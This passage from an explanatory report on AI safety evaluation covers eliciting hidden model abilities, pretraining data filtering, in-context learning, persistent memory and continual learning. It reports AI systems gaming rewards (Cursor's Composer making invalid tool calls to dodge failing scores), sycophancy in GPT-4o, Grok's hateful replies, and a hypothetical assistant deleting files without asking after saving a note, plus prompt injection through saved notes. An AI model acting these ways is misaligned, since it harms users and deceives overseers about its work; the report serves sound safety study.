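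One objection is that the locks were easy to remove because fine-tuning had installed them, and fine-tuning may make only shallow changes. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

A natural hidden ability may be harder to find than one behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues had also just trained their models to use the hidden skill, which probably kept it easy to recover. They did not try to make the password locks resist fine-tuning. According to *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), people have found hidden abilities in real models many times, sometimes long after release.

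### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's math scores, even when it trains only 13 parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates reasoning ability or makes the model use what it already has more often. Much of the argument depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then for that problem

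**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single try. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them half the time and never solves the other four. Its average success rate on one try (pass@1) has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model is expected to solve 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, of the problems, and the trained model only 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 46 tries. So the trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

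Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores are percentages:

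| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once in up to 1,024 tries. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with it already being able to generate them.

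With enough tries, a model can guess the answer to a math problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

But their longest run in the table had 450 steps, and they leave open whether much more training would eventually make a model outperform its base version. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved the trained model's score at high k, but not enough to match the base model's. The narrowing also isn't universal. After training with one of the six algorithms they compared, pass@256 on the 821 problems was 69.7%, slightly above the base model's.

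*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base version. A curriculum usually moves from easier tasks to harder ones. This could help because a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 tries will almost never produce a success to reward when a trainer samples 8 answers. If practice on easier problems raises the chance to 1 in 100, about 8% of such batches will contain a correct answer, which is often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to work. Long training could work the same way, with each stage making the next one possible.

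Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so it would solve almost any problem given an astronomical number of tries. A pass@256 of zero can mean that the ability is absent or only that success is much rarer than 1 in 256. For a safety test, sampling the base model many times can usefully preview what a short run of reinforcement learning could make common, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer or better-designed training could do.

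The evidence is clearer for distillation, which is training on another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model, however many tries each was given. Weight updates can therefore add reasoning ability when the training data demonstrates it.

Earlier distillation may also explain why some later updates are so cheap. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning and a LoRA adapter to train their best model, spending $9 on training and testing. The model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7 before. But they started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled for reasoning. They suspect that the adapter mainly taught it the format of reasoning that earns rewards and left its knowledge largely unchanged.

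### Removing knowledge before pretraining

If a small update can bring out a hidden ability, developers who don't want a model to have a dangerous ability may have to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a classifier that checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

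The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, which O'Brien and colleagues chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models' general abilities didn't noticeably decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on specialist text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard but didn't restore the filtered knowledge at all.

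The experiment stopped at 300 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much training would restore the knowledge completely. That is less than 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding enough good text rather than paying for more training steps. The text and test questions they used cost their original creators more than $200,000.

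Filtering has two other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a system that can search the web. It also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Similarly, no filter could remove everything the coding assistant would need to delete a file without asking.

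### Fine-tuning for the worst case before release

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version is not enough. OpenAI's researchers tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

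OpenAI used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It compared these versions with other open models and with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas.

On one set of long biology questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, so the zero had greatly understated its knowledge. The model also improved on other biology tests but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Browsing is part of the scaffold, so these gains don't all come from changes to the weights.

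In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. The gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error. But a score based on one try per challenge may underestimate what an attacker could achieve with repeated tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of these challenges if it had 367 tries at each. On more realistic simulated networks, it solved none without hints.

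The retrained versions scored below o3 overall. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they had not reached the High threshold in either area (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

This is a much better basis for a release decision than a count of refusals, but the true worst case could exceed this estimate. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. They also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which a determined attacker might try to do.

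OpenAI had also halved the data in several biology-related pretraining datasets, with no clear effect. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. A developer who wants to keep some knowledge out of a model probably has to remove nearly all of the relevant text, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

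### When a model fails a test before fine-tuning

If the coding assistant scores zero on a test of breaking into servers, it may still have the ability, because the company has tested it only with certain prompts, certain tools and a limited number of tries. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to look further. A developer can prompt a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, and can reuse that version for many tests. Or the developer can fine-tune the model on the particular task, which takes more work but can bring out abilities that no known prompt does.

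Fast improvement during fine-tuning suggests that a system already had the ability. In the COBOL example, suppose the assistant translates none of 200 test programs at first. If it translates 60% of them after ten demonstrations, it almost certainly knew COBOL already, and the company should treat the ability as one that any small update might switch on. If it climbs gradually to 60% over 5,000 demonstrations, the training probably taught it most of what it now knows about COBOL. The company can also leave part of the language out of the demonstrations. If they cover only file handling and the assistant also learns to translate COBOL's unusual arithmetic commands correctly, it must have learned those commands somewhere else.

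If the score never rises, the ability may be absent, or the training may have been inadequate. Poor demonstrations can hold a model below its real level, and reinforcement learning can fail because the model never produces a first success to learn from. Evaluators should therefore report how many demonstrations they used, who or what wrote them, how long they trained the model and which tools it had. A finding such as "no sign of the ability after 5,000 expert demonstrations" is useful, but a failed test can't establish that the model lacks the ability, especially if the only evidence is that it refused.

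## Account for behavior that changes while the weights stay fixed

Suppose a company finishes testing its coding assistant and freezes the weights so that the test results stay valid. The assistant can still learn from new text in its input, such as bug reports, files and error messages.

### Learning from the prompt

Consider two prompts for the same frozen language model:

- 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →
- 1 → 4, 2 → 5, 4 →

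A capable model will very probably continue the first prompt with 12, because its examples multiply by three, and the second with 7, because its examples add three. Both prompts end with the same question, so only the examples can explain the different answers. This is in-context learning, a change in behavior caused by the text a model is given, with no change to its weights. The change lasts only as long as the text is there.

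In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 every task as text, usually with 10 to 100 examples, and never updated its weights. On a trivia test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with more. GPT-3 could also use invented words after reading their definitions. For example, when told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other."

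Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognized tasks from pretraining. Their results suggest some of each. The trivia examples didn't contain the answers to the other questions, so they must have helped GPT-3 use knowledge it already had. The meaning of "screeg", however, was new information that came from the prompt. Examples helped larger models more than smaller ones. But on some tasks, such as judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, even the largest model did little better than chance.

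### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, but later models accept prompts long enough to hold a whole training set. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested long prompts on five tasks that involve sorting short texts, such as bank customers' messages about lost cards, into categories. With a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model adapted for long prompts, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

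They also fine-tuned the same model on the same data. On most of the datasets, a LoRA adapter never did better than a long prompt, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best results, but it needed far more examples than would fit in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues think the model mainly looks up the most relevant examples in a long prompt instead of combining them all into a general rule. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept distant examples from influencing each other, which supports this view.

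The gains don't continue indefinitely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models of 2024, leveled off early on one of the tasks. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of mathematics from examples. GPT-5 stopped improving at around 32 examples, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped sharply after 128.

Worked solutions to reasoning problems are less dependable examples than labeled messages. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adding more worked solutions often made ordinary models worse but helped models trained to reason at length. Qwen3-14B improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems when the number of solutions rose from 16 to 128. The order of the solutions also mattered more as their number grew, whereas Bertsch and colleagues found that order mattered less with more labeled messages.

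How much a model learns from its prompt also depends on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to learn from examples in the prompt. The model's accuracy rose by more than 15% as the number of examples increased from 8 to 512, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini. A weight update can therefore change how strongly later text affects a model, and a test with short prompts would miss this change.

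### Does the network run gradient descent on its prompt?

One explanation of in-context learning is that the network trains a small model inside itself while processing its input. The idea relies on attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. An attention layer scores how well the current token matches each earlier one, then adds up information from each in proportion to its score.

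von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can give exactly the same result as one step of gradient descent. Take the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →" and a tiny model y = wx that starts at w = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step with a learning rate of 0.4 gives

**w = (0.4 / 2) × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3**

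and the prediction for 4 is 12. The attention layer never computes w. It multiplies the new input, 4, by each example's input to get scores of 4 and 8, multiplies each score by that example's output, adds the results and scales the total:

**0.2 × (4 × 3 + 8 × 6) = 12**

The two methods always agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. But a single step can be inaccurate. With the examples 1 → 3 and 3 → 9, the same learning rate gives w = 6, although w = 3 fits both examples.

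When von Oswald and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on many problems of this kind, the networks either arrived at this construction or behaved very much like it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one gradient step is the best a single simplified layer can do on random linear problems. But von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

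Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute that the account describes real language models. The networks in the earlier experiments were trained only on the kind of problem they were tested on, while language models learn from ordinary text. The hand-built construction also needs some matrices to consist almost entirely of zeros, over 99.99% at the width of LLaMA-7B, and LLaMA's matrices are much denser. A gradient step on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order can't matter, but shuffling the examples in a prompt does change a language model's answers. When Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with examples and also fine-tuned it on them, the two methods changed its output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

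A later result connects prompts to weight changes without assuming that the network runs gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the list of numbers that an attention layer passes to the next matrix, W. Call it a without the examples in the prompt and a′ with them. Now define

**ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²**

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Multiplying a by the changed matrix gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. So for that token, adding the examples has exactly the same effect as leaving them out and changing W by ΔW, which is a rank-1 update like the smallest LoRA adapter.

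The network never computes this update, and a different token would need a different one. Dherin and colleagues also show how to write a series of such updates as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that simple algebra allows this for any series of updates. For a weights-only rule, the identity matters more than the mechanism, because the network can still behave, on a particular token, as if W had changed even when W is frozen.

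Real models probably use several mechanisms. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes some alternatives to gradient descent. In one, the model uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. Others involve particular attention heads, such as induction heads, which find earlier matches to the current pattern, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that disabled each of these two types of head in turn and found that both support the use of context.

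### One frozen network that can run any program

In theory, changing only the prompt can make a frozen network compute any computable function. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can do this. Each function has one finite prompt, which works for inputs of any length.

They prove this by building the transformer. The prompt contains a program for a simple imaginary computer with two tapes, each divided into cells that hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move along a tape, write to the current cell, jump to another instruction depending on what the cell holds, or halt. For example, this program changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0:

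1. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer runs the program by writing down each step, and it reads this record to determine where it is in the program and what the tapes hold. If the cell holds 1, it records that it jumps to instruction 4, writes a 0, and halts. The transformer can't have memorized every function, since there are infinitely many and its weights are finite. The weights only need to interpret the program that the prompt supplies.

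This transformer is idealized in ways the coding assistant is not. It needs unlimited room for its working text, because a long program can take more steps than any fixed context window can hold. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. The number of bits this requires grows slowly with the length of the computation, but real hardware has a fixed number.

The largest gap is that Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so their theorem does not guarantee that pretraining produces weights that can follow arbitrary programs. Even a model that executes 99.9% of steps correctly would finish a 1,000-step program without an error only about 37% of the time.

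The theorem does show why frozen weights alone don't limit capacity, measured as before by VC dimension. For any finite list of inputs and any pattern of yes and no answers, some prompt makes this one network produce that pattern. If the prompt can grow without limit, the VC dimension is infinite.

Limiting prompt length makes the bound finite again, but it is still large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so a million-token prompt can hold 16.6 million bits, about a third as many as the rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters. Thirteen tokens can hold 216 bits, slightly more than the 13-parameter update that raised a model's math score. A short sentence can therefore distinguish among at least as many behaviors as that update, although a particular model may not respond to the sentence usefully.

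### Can a prompt replace fine-tuning?

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that a base model can approximate its own fine-tuned version, to within any chosen error, if its prompt contains the fine-tuning data. The argument has three steps:

1. Fine-tuning and running a model are finite calculations, so the fine-tuned model's behavior is computable.
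2. Transformers with unlimited resources can compute anything computable, so the base model can compute this behavior too.
3. A prompt containing the fine-tuning examples lets the base model infer the behavior it should reproduce.

The second step is weak because Sharma assumes that the base model's existing weights can run any program, when it is only established that *some* transformer can. The third step assumes that the model learns well from examples, and the error bounds include a term for how far it falls short. The result is therefore that a base model can imitate a fine-tuned one if it is good enough at learning from its prompt.

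Sharma also estimates how many examples this would take. Suppose the goal is to match the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities in 100 contexts, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. The formula gives about 4.6 billion samples. Even at one token each, they would fill a million-token prompt 4,600 times. Sharma describes this as a worst case and suggests retrieving only the most relevant examples, but reports no experiments.

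The comparison by Bertsch and colleagues is better evidence for ordinary tasks. It shows that a prompt can match or beat a small fine-tuning run at sorting messages into categories, but it doesn't show that a prompt could reproduce everything a model learns from a long fine-tuning run.

### Harmful examples in the prompt

Narrow fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, and Nadaf caused similar behavior without changing a model's weights by adding a "reckless" direction to its activations. Text in the prompt can also cause such behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues gave three frontier models prompts full of narrow harmful examples, then asked unrelated questions. With 64 examples, the models gave misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. With 256 examples, the rate was as high as 58%.

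When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the written reasoning in about two thirds of the misaligned cases justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona. This fits the inference account of emergent misalignment, in which a model uses the text to estimate what kind of author it should imitate. The accumulation account can't explain these results, because the weights weren't updated and so no side effects could build up in them. It could still explain part of what happens in fine-tuning.

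Few ordinary conversations contain 64 examples of bad advice. A coding assistant working in a neglected codebase might read hundreds of insecure functions, but they would be code to repair, not its own earlier answers. That difference could matter a great deal, just as it mattered in fine-tuning whether the user had asked for insecure code.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

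Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes more of the statement. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed active for 16 hours. It inserted outdated instructions into the text that Grok received. xAI tested the instructions and identified three as responsible. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to match the tone and context of the post, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

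xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a stray update, and the statement doesn't say how often each instruction changed a reply. Willison, a software developer, noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of xAI's published system prompts. That is consistent with a separate piece of code having inserted it, but it also means that outsiders couldn't check the claim against the published record.

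Independent evidence suggests that instructions alone could move Grok's answers a long way. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. A version sold to businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

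The weights still mattered. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination continued to lean left under every prompt, and a different model might have refused to follow the July 8 instructions. xAI's statement is about what changed that night and doesn't rule out that the model contributed to the result.

A weights-only rule, as defined here, would have forbidden this update because the code that builds the prompt is part of the scaffold, but a promise only to keep the model's weights fixed would have allowed it. Neither would have kept users' posts out of the prompt.

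### Memory that outlasts a session

In-context learning normally ends with the conversation, but a scaffold can save text and supply it again later. Suppose a programmer is annoyed that the coding assistant keeps asking for permission to delete temporary files. The assistant saves a note: "This team doesn't want to confirm deletions." A week later, the scaffold adds the note to the prompt in another programmer's session, and the assistant deletes a folder of test results without asking. Its behavior has changed for the whole team, although the weights and the code are the same.

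Saved skills work similarly. After the assistant solves a difficult problem, it stores the procedure as instructions or a script and reuses it on later tasks. Other systems search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the current request and add them to the prompt. In both cases, adding a file can change the assistant's behavior.

A system's behavior can depend heavily on which saved text it retrieves. When Bertsch and colleagues put a single example in the prompt, choosing a relevant one instead of a random one raised accuracy on bank customers' messages by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, careful selection added only 4.9 points. A single bad note can therefore make an assistant's answers considerably worse if it retrieves only one or two notes.

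Similarity is also an unreliable guide to relevance. Chung and colleagues found that, on math problems and detective stories, worked solutions to the most similar questions helped less than solutions to the most dissimilar ones. They explain that two problems can look alike and still need different methods. The coding assistant could likewise retrieve a saved fix because two bug reports use the same words, then apply it to a bug with a different cause.

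### Changes to text compared with changes to weights

A saved note is far easier to inspect than a weight update. An engineer can search 500 notes for the word "delete", but no comparable search works on 7 billion weights. Still, reading a note doesn't always reveal its effect. For example, an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging sounds harmless, and xAI needed experiments to identify it as part of the problem.

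Text is also easier to remove selectively. If the company deletes one bad note, the other 499 stay as they were. It can undo a whole weight update by restoring an earlier copy, but it can't easily remove what the model learned from one training example out of 5,000. But deleting a note may not be enough if the assistant has already acted on it or used it to write other notes.

The context window limits how much text can affect the assistant at one time, but not how much text can be saved. A collection can be thousands of times larger than the window and supply different passages for different requests. Testing the assistant with one set of notes is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

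The main disadvantage of text is that so many people can change it. Changing the weights requires access to the training system or the stored model, but an outsider can change the prompt by writing something the assistant will read, such as a bug report, a comment in a public code library or a web page. Attackers already hide instructions in such places, which is known as prompt injection. If the assistant saves one of those instructions as a note, the instruction can affect its work for every programmer on the team until somebody finds and deletes the note.

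## Follow a system that keeps learning after release

A saved note changes the coding assistant only through its prompt, but the company could also use each session to update the weights. Suppose a programmer accepts one suggestion, rejects another, and accepts a third but undoes it an hour later. The company can score the first as 1 and the other two as 0, then use the scores as rewards in the same kind of reinforcement learning that trained the assistant before release.

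With periodic releases, the company collects this feedback for weeks or months, trains a new version, tests it, and replaces the old one. Between releases, every programmer uses the same frozen weights. With continual learning, Monday morning's rejections can change the weights by Monday evening, and the assistant in use in June has different weights from the one the company tested in January. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws this contrast using a similar coding assistant. The difference is partly one of degree, since a company that updates its model every few hours still serves frozen weights between updates.

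A weights-only rule permits either approach, because the architecture, training code and scaffold can stay the same throughout.

### How small updates add up

Suppose the company limits every update to a length of 0.001. That doesn't limit where the weights end up after 1,000 updates. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the individual steps, the total distance satisfies

**distance² = 1,000 × 0.001² + 2 × (sum of sᵢ · sⱼ over all pairs of steps)**

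The product sᵢ · sⱼ is positive if two steps point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. If the steps come in opposite pairs, they cancel and the weights end where they began. If the directions are random, the products average to zero and the distance is about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. If every step points the same way, the distance is 1.

Even a slight direction shared by the updates matters in the long run. Suppose each update moves the weights by 0.0001 in the same direction and by about 0.001 in a random one. After 1,000 updates, the shared part adds up to 0.1 and the random part to about 0.03. After 100,000 updates, they add up to 10 and about 0.3.

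User feedback can easily push updates in the same direction. Whenever the coding assistant asks before deleting a file, a busy programmer has to stop and answer. If programmers score those sessions a little lower on average, each batch of feedback makes the assistant a little less likely to ask.

Suppose the assistant initially has a one in a thousand chance of deleting a file without asking, and each update multiplies the odds of this by 1.01.

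| Updates | Chance of deleting without asking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 700 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

No single update changes the chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small for a test with a few hundred requests to detect. The KL divergence between consecutive versions never exceeds about 0.00001 nats, but the divergence from the original to the last version is about 3 nats. A company that compared each version only with the one before it could approve all 1,000 updates.

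Real feedback won't push this steadily in one direction, because programmers who lose files will complain. But that correction depends on people noticing the damage and on the company counting it in the reward.

### Why new training can erase old behavior

Training on a new task can also damage behavior unrelated to that task. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

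Learning a new task can worsen a network's performance on an old one even when the network has enough capacity for both. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (a − 1)² on the old task and (a + b)² on the new one. After learning the old task, the network is at a = 1, b = 0. It could do both tasks perfectly at a = 1, b = −1. But the new loss has the same gradient for both weights, so training lowers them equally and stops at a = 0.5, b = −0.5. The new loss is now zero, while the old loss has risen from 0 to 0.25.

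Nothing in the update formula would have prevented this, because the gradient came only from the new task. If the training data had included some examples of the old task, gradient descent would have moved toward the solution that works for both.

A model also learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and the same weights store that behavior. Ordinary coding sessions contain few requests for malware, so they give the assistant little practice at refusing them.

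The form of the new data may matter too. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in work described below, cite earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. New training that teaches the model to start with a short answer could weaken those refusals, even if every answer in the data is harmless.

If users reward the assistant for giving in when they object to a refusal, the updates directly train it to refuse less. This is different from forgetting, and the examples that would prevent forgetting might not be enough to counter it.

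### Safety after several harmless fine-tunes

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used LoRA adapters to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on a series of ordinary subjects, and measured safety after each stage. For each of the first three subjects, they used 5,000 examples and three passes through the data. Their safety score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are from social bias.

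| Latest subject | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 |
| Law | 61.5 |
| Code | 43.6 |
| Finance | 32.7 |
| Science | 24.9 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The losses grew over the first three stages, from 13 points to 17 and then 18. They shrank afterwards, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the refusal rate approaching its floor. All six orders of the first three subjects gave similar final scores, between 40.5 and 44.9. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 after three stages.

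Over the same three stages, Llama's average score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7 and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, from 46.1 to 44.8, so a company tracking only usefulness would have seen the model improve.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in three newer models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on four benign datasets in sequence: general instructions, grade-school math, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from a standard set (the attack success rate) and averaged this over the four stages.

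| Model | Before | Average over four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not given | 16.6% |

The rates varied a lot between stages, so these averages aren't the rates of the finished models. Bach and colleagues put the general instructions first partly to reduce excessive refusals, so some loosening was intentional. But a model that complies with more than a third of harmful requests has loosened far too much.

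Across the three models, loss of ordinary skill didn't predict loss of safety. Training on medical questions cut Qwen3's math accuracy by 32.5 points, to 44.1%, but Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate. LLaMA-3.1 had the highest, even though its average performance on earlier tasks barely changed.

The exact safety scores for Llama-2 deserve some caution. An average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%, even if the other two parts are perfect, whereas Bach and colleagues measured 38% to 40% for their fine-tuned models on the same benchmark. Different scoring methods might explain part of the gap. Both experiments also trained small models for several stages without repairing any damage in between, so they are better evidence of what can accumulate unattended than of what a careful company would release. (Both papers propose methods that reduce the losses, which a later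 section covers.)

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

User feedback has caused trouble in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

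OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift larger.

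OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. So users had the faulty model for several days, even though OpenAI still had the old weights.

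This was one of five major periodic updates to GPT-4o in about a year, not continual learning. But the user trial couldn't independently check the new reward, because both depended on whether people liked the answers. A continual learner with approval as both its reward and its main test has the same weakness at every update.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, comes much closer to continual learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

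Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current model and turning users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours. Speed helps because the feedback comes from nearly the same model that Cursor is training. Feedback on an older model is harder to learn from and makes it easier to push a behavior too far.

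In a comparison test on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, its model for suggesting edits as people type. Releasing a version of Tab and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

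Jackson and colleagues also report two cases where Composer learned to earn rewards in ways nobody wanted.

In one case, Composer learned to make invalid calls to tools, such as the one that reads files. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a bad score on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

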